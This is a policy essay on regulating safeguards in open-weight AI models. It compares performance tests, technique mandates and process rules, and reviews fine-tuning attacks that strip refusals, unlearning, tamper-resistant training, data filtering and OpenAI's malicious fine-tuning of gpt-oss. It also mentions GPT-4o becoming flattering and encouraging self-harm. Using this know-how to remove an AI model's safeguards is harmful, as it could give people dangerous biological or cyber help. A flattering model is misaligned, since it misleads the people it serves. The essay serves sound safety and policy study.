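# Safeguards on open-weight AI models: requiring a test result or requiring a method

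## Open weights, removable safeguards and the kinds of rule a regulator can write

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually build safeguards into such a model before release, most often by training it to decline dangerous requests, such as for help with a biological weapon. Anyone who has the parameters can then try to train the safeguards away. A government that wants these safeguards to last can write three kinds of rule. A performance test requires a result, such as a safeguard that still works after a set amount of attack, and leaves the method to the developer. A technique mandate requires a named method, such as removing hazardous text from the training data. A process rule requires the developer to write, follow and disclose a safety plan. Most new AI law takes this last approach.

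### What a release hands over

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it needs far less computing power. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on a collection of X-rays.

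Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it usually declines them. This changes how the model responds but may leave its underlying knowledge intact, in which case an attacker who removes the refusals doesn't need to teach the model anything.

A company that keeps its weights private can add safeguards outside the model, such as input and output filters, customer identity checks and monitoring for misuse. Releasing the weights openly removes most of this protection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship filters with the weights, but a user running the model can trivially switch them off. A safeguard meant to persist after release therefore has to be built into the weights themselves.

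The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. A host can take a model down, which will stop many casual misusers, but copies already on other people's machines remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a closed model can be opened later but an open one cannot be closed. This description is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight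 models, co-wrote the framework.

The same framework details the benefits of releasing weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model and check the developer's claims about it. Organisations can run it on their own premises without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. A rule that makes release too expensive sacrifices some of these benefits, while a rule that fails to protect anything leaves in place risks that grow as models become more capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b already scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk.

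### The developer moves once

A fine-tuning attack is further training of a released model to remove its safeguards or restore a hazardous capability. It is one form of tampering, which also includes deleting parts of the network, merging it with another model and making other direct changes to its workings. These attacks are not new. Mazeika (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk on a paper of the same name, recalled that a little fine-tuning removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2, he thought within a week of its release. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's refusals.

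The problem is hard because the developer acts only once, before release, and the attacker acts afterwards. The attacker can study the finished weights, choose the data and the training method and, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) stresses, decide how long to train. If the first attempt fails, the attacker can try again with different settings.

The paper behind Mazeika's talk, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), states the contest formally, and a simplified version is useful for thinking about rules. Let θ stand for the released weights. Let B be the attack budget: the data, training steps, computing power and skill that the attacker can spend. Let A(θ, B) be the set of all models that the attacker could reach from θ within that budget. The developer wants to choose θ so that

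minimum of safety(θ′), over every θ′ in A(θ, B)

stays high, while the released model remains good at ordinary work. Raising B can only add models to the set, so the minimum can fall or stay put, but it can't rise. The paper's example of a budget is 500 steps of fine-tuning, a step being one small adjustment of the weights. It leaves out attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost, because they could train a model of their own with no safeguards in it. Durability, meaning how far a safeguard keeps working under tampering, is therefore always durability against some budget. Casper and colleagues say much the same in practical terms: enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and the most a developer can hope for is to make the job onerous.

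*A Few Steps Further* points out that the attacker needs a model that is both harmful and still competent, so the developer's defence can also succeed if the attack wrecks the model's general ability.

It is unclear how onerous removing a safeguard has to be. Casper and colleagues warn that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues argue that the very largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise just to run and fine-tune, which confines the danger mostly to well-resourced attackers. Both can be right, for models of different sizes. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that their point offers limited reassurance, because a single copy without safeguards can circulate like any other file. The relevant budget is therefore that of the most capable person willing to share such a copy.

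### Safeguards that a rule could name

Pretraining-data filtering removes hazardous text before a model is trained. The developer runs automatic classifiers over the collected documents and discards those they flag. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, whereas a refusal-trained model already has it and the attacker only has to get past the refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes curation of training data as a state-of-the-art method for open models. The developer has to choose filtering before pretraining, because filtering the data afterwards doesn't remove what the model has learned. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from pasting the missing material, such as a textbook chapter, into the conversation.

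In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it loses, or appears to lose, a specific body of knowledge while keeping the rest. Some methods cut out parts of the network, and others add noise to the internal signals that hazardous text produces. Attackers have often restored the seemingly lost knowledge with brief fine-tuning.

Tamper-resistant training simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them. In the version Mazeika described, the developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, then runs two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack on the current weights. The outer loop adjusts those weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time, while a second term in the training objective protects the model's ordinary abilities. Developers hope this resistance carries over to attacks that weren't simulated, but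 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a few dozen examples can undo current methods of this type.

### Coglianese's grid

Regulators faced the choice between requiring results and requiring methods long before AI, and their terms for it are confusing. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts rules by whether they command an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they aim at one contributor to the problem (narrow, or "micro") or at the whole problem (broad, or "macro"). A US National Academies committee that included Coglianese adopted the scheme for its study of dangerous industries, and the everyday examples below come from the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. The entries for AI apply the same scheme to open-weight models.

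| | Means: do this | Ends: achieve this |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Put up a hazard sign in a set colour scheme. *For AI: a technique mandate* | Show that everyone can leave the building within a set time. *For AI: a performance test* |
| **Broad** | Run a safety management programme and revise it at regular intervals. *For AI: a process rule* | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. *For AI: liability for harm* |

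A performance test is narrow because the ultimate harm is an attack on people, and the test measures only one step toward it, a tampered model's ability to help. An attack could still happen by another route after a developer passes the test, and failing it doesn't mean that any harm will follow.

Liability rules hold parties responsible for harm but leave developers to decide how to prevent it. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt that liability is sufficient on its own for general-purpose AI. It applies only after someone has been harmed, and a court would have to divide the blame among the original developer, whoever adapted the model and whoever used it. With open weights, these parties may be in different countries and have no connection to each other, and paying damages does not undo the release of the weights. Liability seems better suited to supplementing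 another rule than to replacing it.

The grid also helps prevent confusion over terms. The National Academies found that some professionals use "performance-based" for rules that require a measured result, while others use it for rules that require a management plan. Documentation requirements can also be hard to classify, because their category depends on their purpose. A requirement to record how the developer carried out unlearning belongs with the technique mandates if its purpose is to let an inspector confirm the work was done, but it is closer to a process rule if it is meant to make the developer study its own contribution to the danger.

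Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour process rules for AI, arguing that AI's uses are too varied and change too fast for a regulator to specify methods or results in advance. They also allow narrow rules where the risk is well specified. Resistance to fine-tuning in a single hazardous field seems a fair candidate for that exception, because the danger is specific and testers can at least try to measure it, though they may not be able to measure it well.

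### One model, three clauses

Suppose a developer plans to release Model M, a large language model, with open weights, and the regulator fears that a tampered copy could help someone make a biological weapon. The model, the clauses and the numbers in them are invented.

*Performance test (invented clause):*

> Before release, an independent tester shall run fine-tuning attacks on Model M, each of up to 10,000 training steps, using up to 50 million words of biological text that the tester chooses. After every attack, Model M's score on the regulator's test of hazardous biology shall be no more than five percentage points above that of a comparison model that was never trained on hazardous biology text.

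*Technique mandate (invented clause):*

> Before pretraining Model M, the developer shall run a classifier from the regulator's list over the whole training corpus and delete every document the classifier marks as hazardous biology. After training, the developer shall apply a listed unlearning method and file a record of the settings it used.

*Process rule (invented clause):*

> Before releasing Model M, the developer shall publish a plan that explains how others could misuse a tampered copy, which safeguards the developer has chosen and why it thinks they are sufficient. The developer shall follow the plan, and an outside auditor shall report each year on whether it has.

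Under the performance test, the developer may filter its training data, apply unlearning, rehearse attacks, or do nothing if Model M is too weak at biology to pose a risk, but it cannot be sure in advance that it will pass. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that filtering has failed, and may then have to retrain from scratch. By then it would have spent most of the money. Under the technique mandate, the developer knows its duties before pretraining starts. It complies once it has cleaned the corpus, applied the unlearning method and filed the record, even if an afternoon of fine-tuning restores what was removed. Under the process rule, it could choose filtering, or refusal training alone, so long as its plan gives reasons and it follows the plan, and nobody would have to attack the model to test the safeguards.

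The performance clause is tightly specified, so someone has to justify every number in it. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, a report on a workshop of regulators and scholars, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002) compare tight and loose rules for vegetation beside a railway line. A tight rule keeps it at least three feet from the track, while a loose one says that it must not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility. A loose rule for Model M would say that its safeguards must withstand foreseeable tampering. The regulator would not have to set numbers, but the developer would not know exactly what was required. The report also notes that performance standards are easier to run where an agency can measure actual performance, as with smoke from a chimney, than where it has to predict it. A fine-tuning test involves both, because the score is a real measurement of Model M but its usefulness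 depends on a forecast of what attackers will try later.

The first two clauses can also have the same effect in practice. Coglianese (2019) points out in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that a rule about ends offers no more flexibility than a rule about means if only one method can currently achieve the required end. If filtering were the only method that could get Model M through its test, the performance clause would in effect require filtering, at least until someone found another way.

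Better drafting cannot settle much of the disagreement over these clauses. Some people want the test to measure the hazardous ability that Model M shows after an attack, while others want it to measure whether the model still refuses. People also disagree about proof, because an outsider can repeat an attack on public weights but may struggle to establish which documents a developer deleted before training. Developers will learn to satisfy whatever wording they face, perhaps by preparing for the named test, setting the classifier leniently or writing a plan that promises little. Attackers will also improve, so it matters how long a listed method remains effective, and who removes it from the list when it fails while models that relied on it are still in circulation. Older safety fields have some experience with these problems, and with a compromise that Coglianese and colleagues describe,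 in which a firm may use its own method if it can show that this method works as well as the prescribed one.

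## The case for requiring a measured result

Supporters of performance tests argue that the public wants to prevent anyone from getting dangerous help from a model that someone has tampered with. The developer's method, such as filtering data or applying unlearning, matters to the public only if it achieves this. If a rule requires the result directly, nobody has to assume that a sensible-looking method works.

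That assumption has already failed at least once. Bio-foundation models learn from DNA and protein sequences, and some developers leave dangerous pathogens out of the training data before they release the weights. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a joint test of this precaution by Scale, Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Their paper, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, reports that fine-tuning quickly restored the excluded knowledge in some cases. The developer of such a model would still comply with a rule that required filtering. Casper and colleagues cite language models in which filtering held up better, so the finding isn't a reason to reject filtering, but it does mean that proof of filtering is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

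Requiring a result also leaves room for methods that nobody has invented yet. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, illustrate this with cars. A rule that requires a particular catalytic converter, instead of capping emissions, discourages or even outlaws a different design that might work better. They concede that agencies often prescribe the design anyway, because results can be hard to measure and firms like to be certain they comply. Their examples come from transport, not AI, but the argument seems stronger in a young field. Casper and colleagues list six families of tamper-resistant unlearning and note that nobody has thoroughly compared them all. A regulator who required one of them today would have little basis for the choice.

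If a law lists approved methods and attackers learn to defeat one, somebody has to amend the list. Under a performance test, the next model that relies on that method fails, and its developer has to find something better. No new legislation is needed. This works only if testers are free to use the new attack. A law that specified the attacks as well as the limit would go out of date much as a list of methods does.

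### Who asks for what

Some prominent calls for testing are more general than such a rule. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that his company had never advocated banning open models. Anthropic's own leading models are closed, and some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks open models may carry more risk, but he wants testing to settle whether they do and whether developers can reduce it. He did not ask that a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, so a regulator could meet his request by testing each model only as released, and would then learn little about a tampered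 copy.

OpenAI made a similarly general request that September. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), the company wants common testing protocols, independent assessment and mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a tiered system in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods. If a model is above the threshold, its developer might let only credentialed researchers download it, or let them work with it in a closed environment without giving them the weights. The proposal supports requiring a performance test but doesn't define the test's content. It identifies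 fine-tuning as a main reason why open release is dangerous, but doesn't specify an attack that a model must withstand.

Casper and colleagues call specifically for tampering evaluations, which they consider necessary for assessing the real risks of open models, but they are setting out a research agenda and say that no standard procedure exists. OpenAI has committed to a similar principle for its own releases. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that testing an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, "including by fine-tuning". Those calling for binding rules want testing in general, and those who want the tests to include fine-tuning attacks have not asked for a legal pass mark, so neither group proposes a law requiring a model to survive a specified attack.

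### The standard written out

Such a law would need a durability standard. The formula in the previous section described what a developer hopes to achieve. A regulator needs the same contest in the form of a limit:

maximum of H(a(θ)), over every attack a in C with cost(a) ≤ B, must be no more than L

If anyone carries out an attack of the stated kinds on the released weights, within the stated budget, the resulting model's score on a test of hazardous ability must not exceed the limit.

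| Term | Meaning | What the drafter must fix |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The released weights | Whether testers get the final version or a late draft, and whether smaller versions of the model need their own test |
| C | The class of attacks | Whether it contains only fine-tuning, or also pruning, merging with other models and storing the weights at lower precision |
| cost(a), B | What an attack uses up, and the most it may use | The unit (training steps, words of data, money, expert hours) and the amount |
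| H | The hazardous score | The questions, the number of tries at each, and whether the model may use tools such as a web browser |
| L | The limit | A fixed score, or a margin above some comparison model |

The word "every" causes the most trouble. An attacker has many settings to choose, and Casper and colleagues consider it computationally prohibitive to try all the combinations, so testers can only try a sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comparison model for Model M scores 40%, so that L is 45%. The best of twenty attacks gets Model M to 43%, and it passes. A year later someone devises another attack, within the budget, that gets it to 52%. Model M had been in breach of the standard since its release, and nobody knew. Testers can't show that a model meets the standard, however many attacks fail. A workable clause therefore has to say how much effort testers must make, and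 a pass means only that they found no successful attack with that much effort.

The formula has no term for a safeguard, so a model too weak to be dangerous passes without one, unless H measures refusals instead. This matters when interpreting the one large test of this kind that a developer has described in detail.

### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI attacked the model using a procedure that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of roughly seven figures in US dollars, but without enough money to build a comparable model from scratch. The attack was mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many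 answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI ran it on the same system it uses to train its own reasoning models.

The team began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model kept its general abilities. The team then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it a mix of public and internal biology datasets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The team therefore used another OpenAI model, o3, to plant errors in real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 hacking challenges in a simulated terminal.

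The biology results were mixed. The table combines the findings of Wallace and colleagues with the expert scores in the model card.

| Test | What the model must do | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions that need field contacts or hands-on experience | 80% by consensus | Below the consensus, about level with o3 |
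| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published protocol | 54% by consensus, 42% for the median expert | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for protocols that are not online | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below |

The released model had scored zero on the first of these because it refused to answer. The training achieved little in cybersecurity. The model improved by less than the margin of error on professional-level challenges, and it solved none of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional challenges, which might be practical against copied code but would probably attract attention on a live system.

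OpenAI asked two questions about these scores. The first was whether the model had reached "High" capability under its internal safety policy, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 overall, and OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. The second was whether the release would add much to what people could already download, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to" the decision to release, alongside other considerations. Nobody had publicly agreed beforehand that a certain score would stop the release.

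Under the formula, gpt-oss stayed below the limit because it wasn't yet good enough at biology or hacking, even though its refusals had failed completely. The study is good evidence that a developer can run a demanding attack before release and learn from it, but it doesn't show a safeguard surviving one.

It also supports the argument that requiring a method can't replace requiring a result. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the model's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. To test the effect, the team removed the refusals from o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two models scored about the same on biology. OpenAI would have satisfied a rule that required filtering, with little visible effect on what the model could do. The team adds that an attacker might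 not gain much by putting the missing text back, but lists its failure to test this as a limitation.

The limit, L, is the least satisfactory part of the exercise. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of three outside reviewers of the method. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what it published. OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and adopted 11 of the 22 it received. METR pressed for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasons for choosing them. The thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so a great deal seemed to depend on the fourth, ProtocolQA. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran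 the models on a corrected one. A regulator who copied the exercise would have to publish L before outsiders could check the verdict.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, because the baseline can change as new models come out. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released during the testing, and gpt-oss no longer stood out against them, even though it hadn't become any safer. If every release may exceed the best existing model by two points, five releases can raise the available hazard by ten points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognize this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Their comparison was stricter on gpt-oss in one respect, because they had not fine-tuned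 the rival models, which probably had more hazardous ability than their scores indicated.

### Other developers since then

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, find its approach sensible as far as it goes, but object that it rests on a moving target and an internal framework without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release.

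Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) openly states that the company did not test malicious fine-tuning, on the assumption that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta tested its 32-billion-parameter coding model against other open models, found it no more dangerous and released the weights. It plans to include fine-tuning attacks in future. OpenAI had assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, so the two companies used very different values of B. Meta's assumption looks weak because it overlooks the expert who shares a modified copy, and because AI agents increasingly supply the engineering skill that an attacker lacks, as the essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out. Meta's own results also show how a test without such attacks can underestimate a model. On one set of hacking challenges, gpt-oss solved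 none of the hard ones, and Meta suspects that this was partly because the model sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the task. A tester could easily conclude from such answers that the model was unable to do it.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, came closer to OpenAI's practice with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it released in July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes testing variants with their refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The company also commissioned tests from four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and cybersecurity. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) credits OpenAI with the framework for such tests. The paper calls a finding that a model doesn't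 advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities important but insufficient, since a model that is easier to use or customise could still give more people access to harmful abilities. The company says it has not yet written a complete release standard and still has to decide, for example, what evidence should justify opening a model further and what evidence should prevent it.

These tests are voluntary, and each company chose its own attack, comparison and limit. A common rule would at least make the results easier to compare. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss with some of the best training tools in the industry, and a company with poorer tools would probably measure a lower hazard score on the same model. An independent tester with a fixed budget would remove that distortion, but would cost money. A common rule might also be hard on small developers. Amodei speaks favourably of proposals to exempt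 less capable models, which would spare most startups and academics.

### If no safeguard passes

The obvious objection is that no capable model may be able to meet a serious durability standard. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same methods, the best hold for only several hundred steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The invented clause for Model M allowed 10,000 steps. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier.

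Supporters can reply that a failed test would still be useful. If every available safeguard gives way within an afternoon, the public is better off learning this from a tester than from an attacker, and governments would have reason to spend more on other defences, such as screening DNA orders. Some models would also pass, since gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's High threshold even when it no longer refused requests. The standard would start to restrict releases as open models became more capable. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues, and say that safe releases will then probably need new approaches, such as ways to stop users tuning a model towards certain tasks. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may end up too capable for any tier of open release. If none of the most capable models could pass the standard, it would in effect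 ban their open release.

The reply is a good argument for requiring developers to run the attack and publish the score. It is a weaker argument for a pass mark, because a government could get all of the information without forbidding anything. To justify a pass mark, supporters have to argue that nobody can recall the weights once they are released, so a bad score published with the release or later comes too late to be of much use.

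## The case for requiring named practices, above all filtering of training data

Nobody can recall released weights, which is also a reason to intervene before a model has learned anything dangerous. A durability test comes at the end of training, when the hazardous ability may already exist. A technique mandate can apply as soon as the developer assembles its training data. Under a mandate, the developer also knows in advance what will count as compliance.

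Requiring a named practice also means that developers don't have to build dangerous models to test safe ones. To find out how harmful gpt-oss could become, OpenAI trained versions of it for biology and hacking, which it then had to keep in house. If a law required this test for every capable open model, many companies and testers would hold versions worth stealing. The test is also expensive, and few small developers could match OpenAI's budget and training tools.

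Filtering looks far cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute considers training data curation one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, along with audits that have full access to the model. Much of the evidence for this comes from a study that the institute helped carry out.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data that contained almost nothing about biological threats, then tried to teach them the subject. The team came from the institute, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI.

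The team first used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons, such as changes that make a virus more infectious. A simple program then searched all the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main training set, stayed in. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small language model that the team had trained on some 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous text from ordinary biology and from everything else. The pipeline deleted documents that the classifier scored above a threshold.

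The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and cost roughly $11,500, at $4 an hour per chip. The classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train a model.

The researchers used both filtering stages in only one of the two phases of training. The main phase used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, and they deleted every document the word list caught, 8.42% of the total. The finishing phase used 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material, and they tried filtering it with and without the classifier. The word list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, because it cleared nearly half of the documents the list had caught. Either version would satisfy a law that required only "filtering".

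O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version of the test, in which the tester never shows the model the options side by side and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each one. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, and did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

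The researchers then attacked each model by fine-tuning it for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text from the documents that had supplied the word list. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout. The researchers also tested unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method used after training that scrambles the internal signals hazardous text produces. Before any attack, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice version. Under fine-tuning, filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This matters for a public release because many users will fine-tune a model for innocent reasons.

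### What an attacker still needs

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly the number needed to recover the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as the number the safeguard withstood.

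Either way, the attacker needs suitable text. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that a dangerous collection could be harder to assemble. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the difficulty of gathering the text. But once someone has gathered it, they can pass the files on. Filtering also produces such a collection, because the deleted documents include the ones an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private. A mandate would put a similar collection on the servers of every developer it covered, so supporters of filtering can't quite claim that their rule leaves nothing dangerous to guard.

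A filtered model can also use information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Circuit breaking prevented this, and the team recommends using it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it without help. That is more reassuring for a simple fact than for a long procedure that a novice can find but can't follow. O'Brien has separately warned that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

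Filtering also seems to work only for removing knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, their models sometimes became easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, which appear in only a few documents, whereas it can be abusive without any specific knowledge. A filtering mandate would therefore suit biological risks much better than harassment.

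### Larger models and other subjects

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are far smaller than Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. The best evidence for a leading open model comes from gpt-oss-120b, and it is discouraging because OpenAI's filtering made little visible difference to the model's abilities in biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how a developer does it.

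Trends among small models are more encouraging, because filtering worked better as the models grew. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them, and both methods showed this trend. At the largest size, deleting documents left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing, and hiding words and phrases left it no better than one trained with a seven-thousandth. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

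In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests at 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed only about one and a half times as much text to undo ordinary document filtering as to undo a leading unlearning method. Hiding phrases raised this to thirteen times. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering, but over a different rival method. The measures also differed, since Rathi and Radford tracked how well a model predicts medical papers and *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions. The tenfold figure is therefore probably not safe to write into law.

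In biology models, users may be able to undo filtering because the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size, but performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences closed the gap for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle in much larger models.

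Cybersecurity is harder still, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question for filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide some early evidence in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the software company AE Studio and Anthropic. They trained models of 800 million parameters on general text plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist computer code. Filtering out the sensitive subjects made the models strongly resistant to later fine-tuning, but an unlearning method did not. This result is an average over different combinations of the four subjects, and it measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can break into a computer.

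That study mainly tested an alternative to filtering called GRAM. The developer adds a small group of neurons to each layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology neurons do most of the learning, and the developer often freezes the general-purpose weights. Most of the virology knowledge therefore ends up in these added neurons, which form a module that the developer can delete. Without the module, the model performed much like one never trained on the subject and resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model. These results held for virology in models of up to 5 billion parameters. A developer could keep the complete model for vetted laboratories and publish the weights without the module.

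GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. A filter lets unlabelled hazardous text through, and the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, the relevant module still absorbed much of that text. But real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be as random as the ones in this experiment. Roland and colleagues also say they don't yet know how to train such a model to follow instructions. In his July 2026 statement asking for mandatory testing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited this research as a promising way to make open models safer. The company's summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, is more cautious. It says Anthropic has not used GRAM in any products and may never do so, and that some dangerous knowledge could be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

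### What developers disclose

Several large developers already say that they filter their training data. OpenAI reports that for gpt-oss it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. It is vaguer about GPT-5, a closed model, saying that it used safety classifiers to help keep out harmful content.

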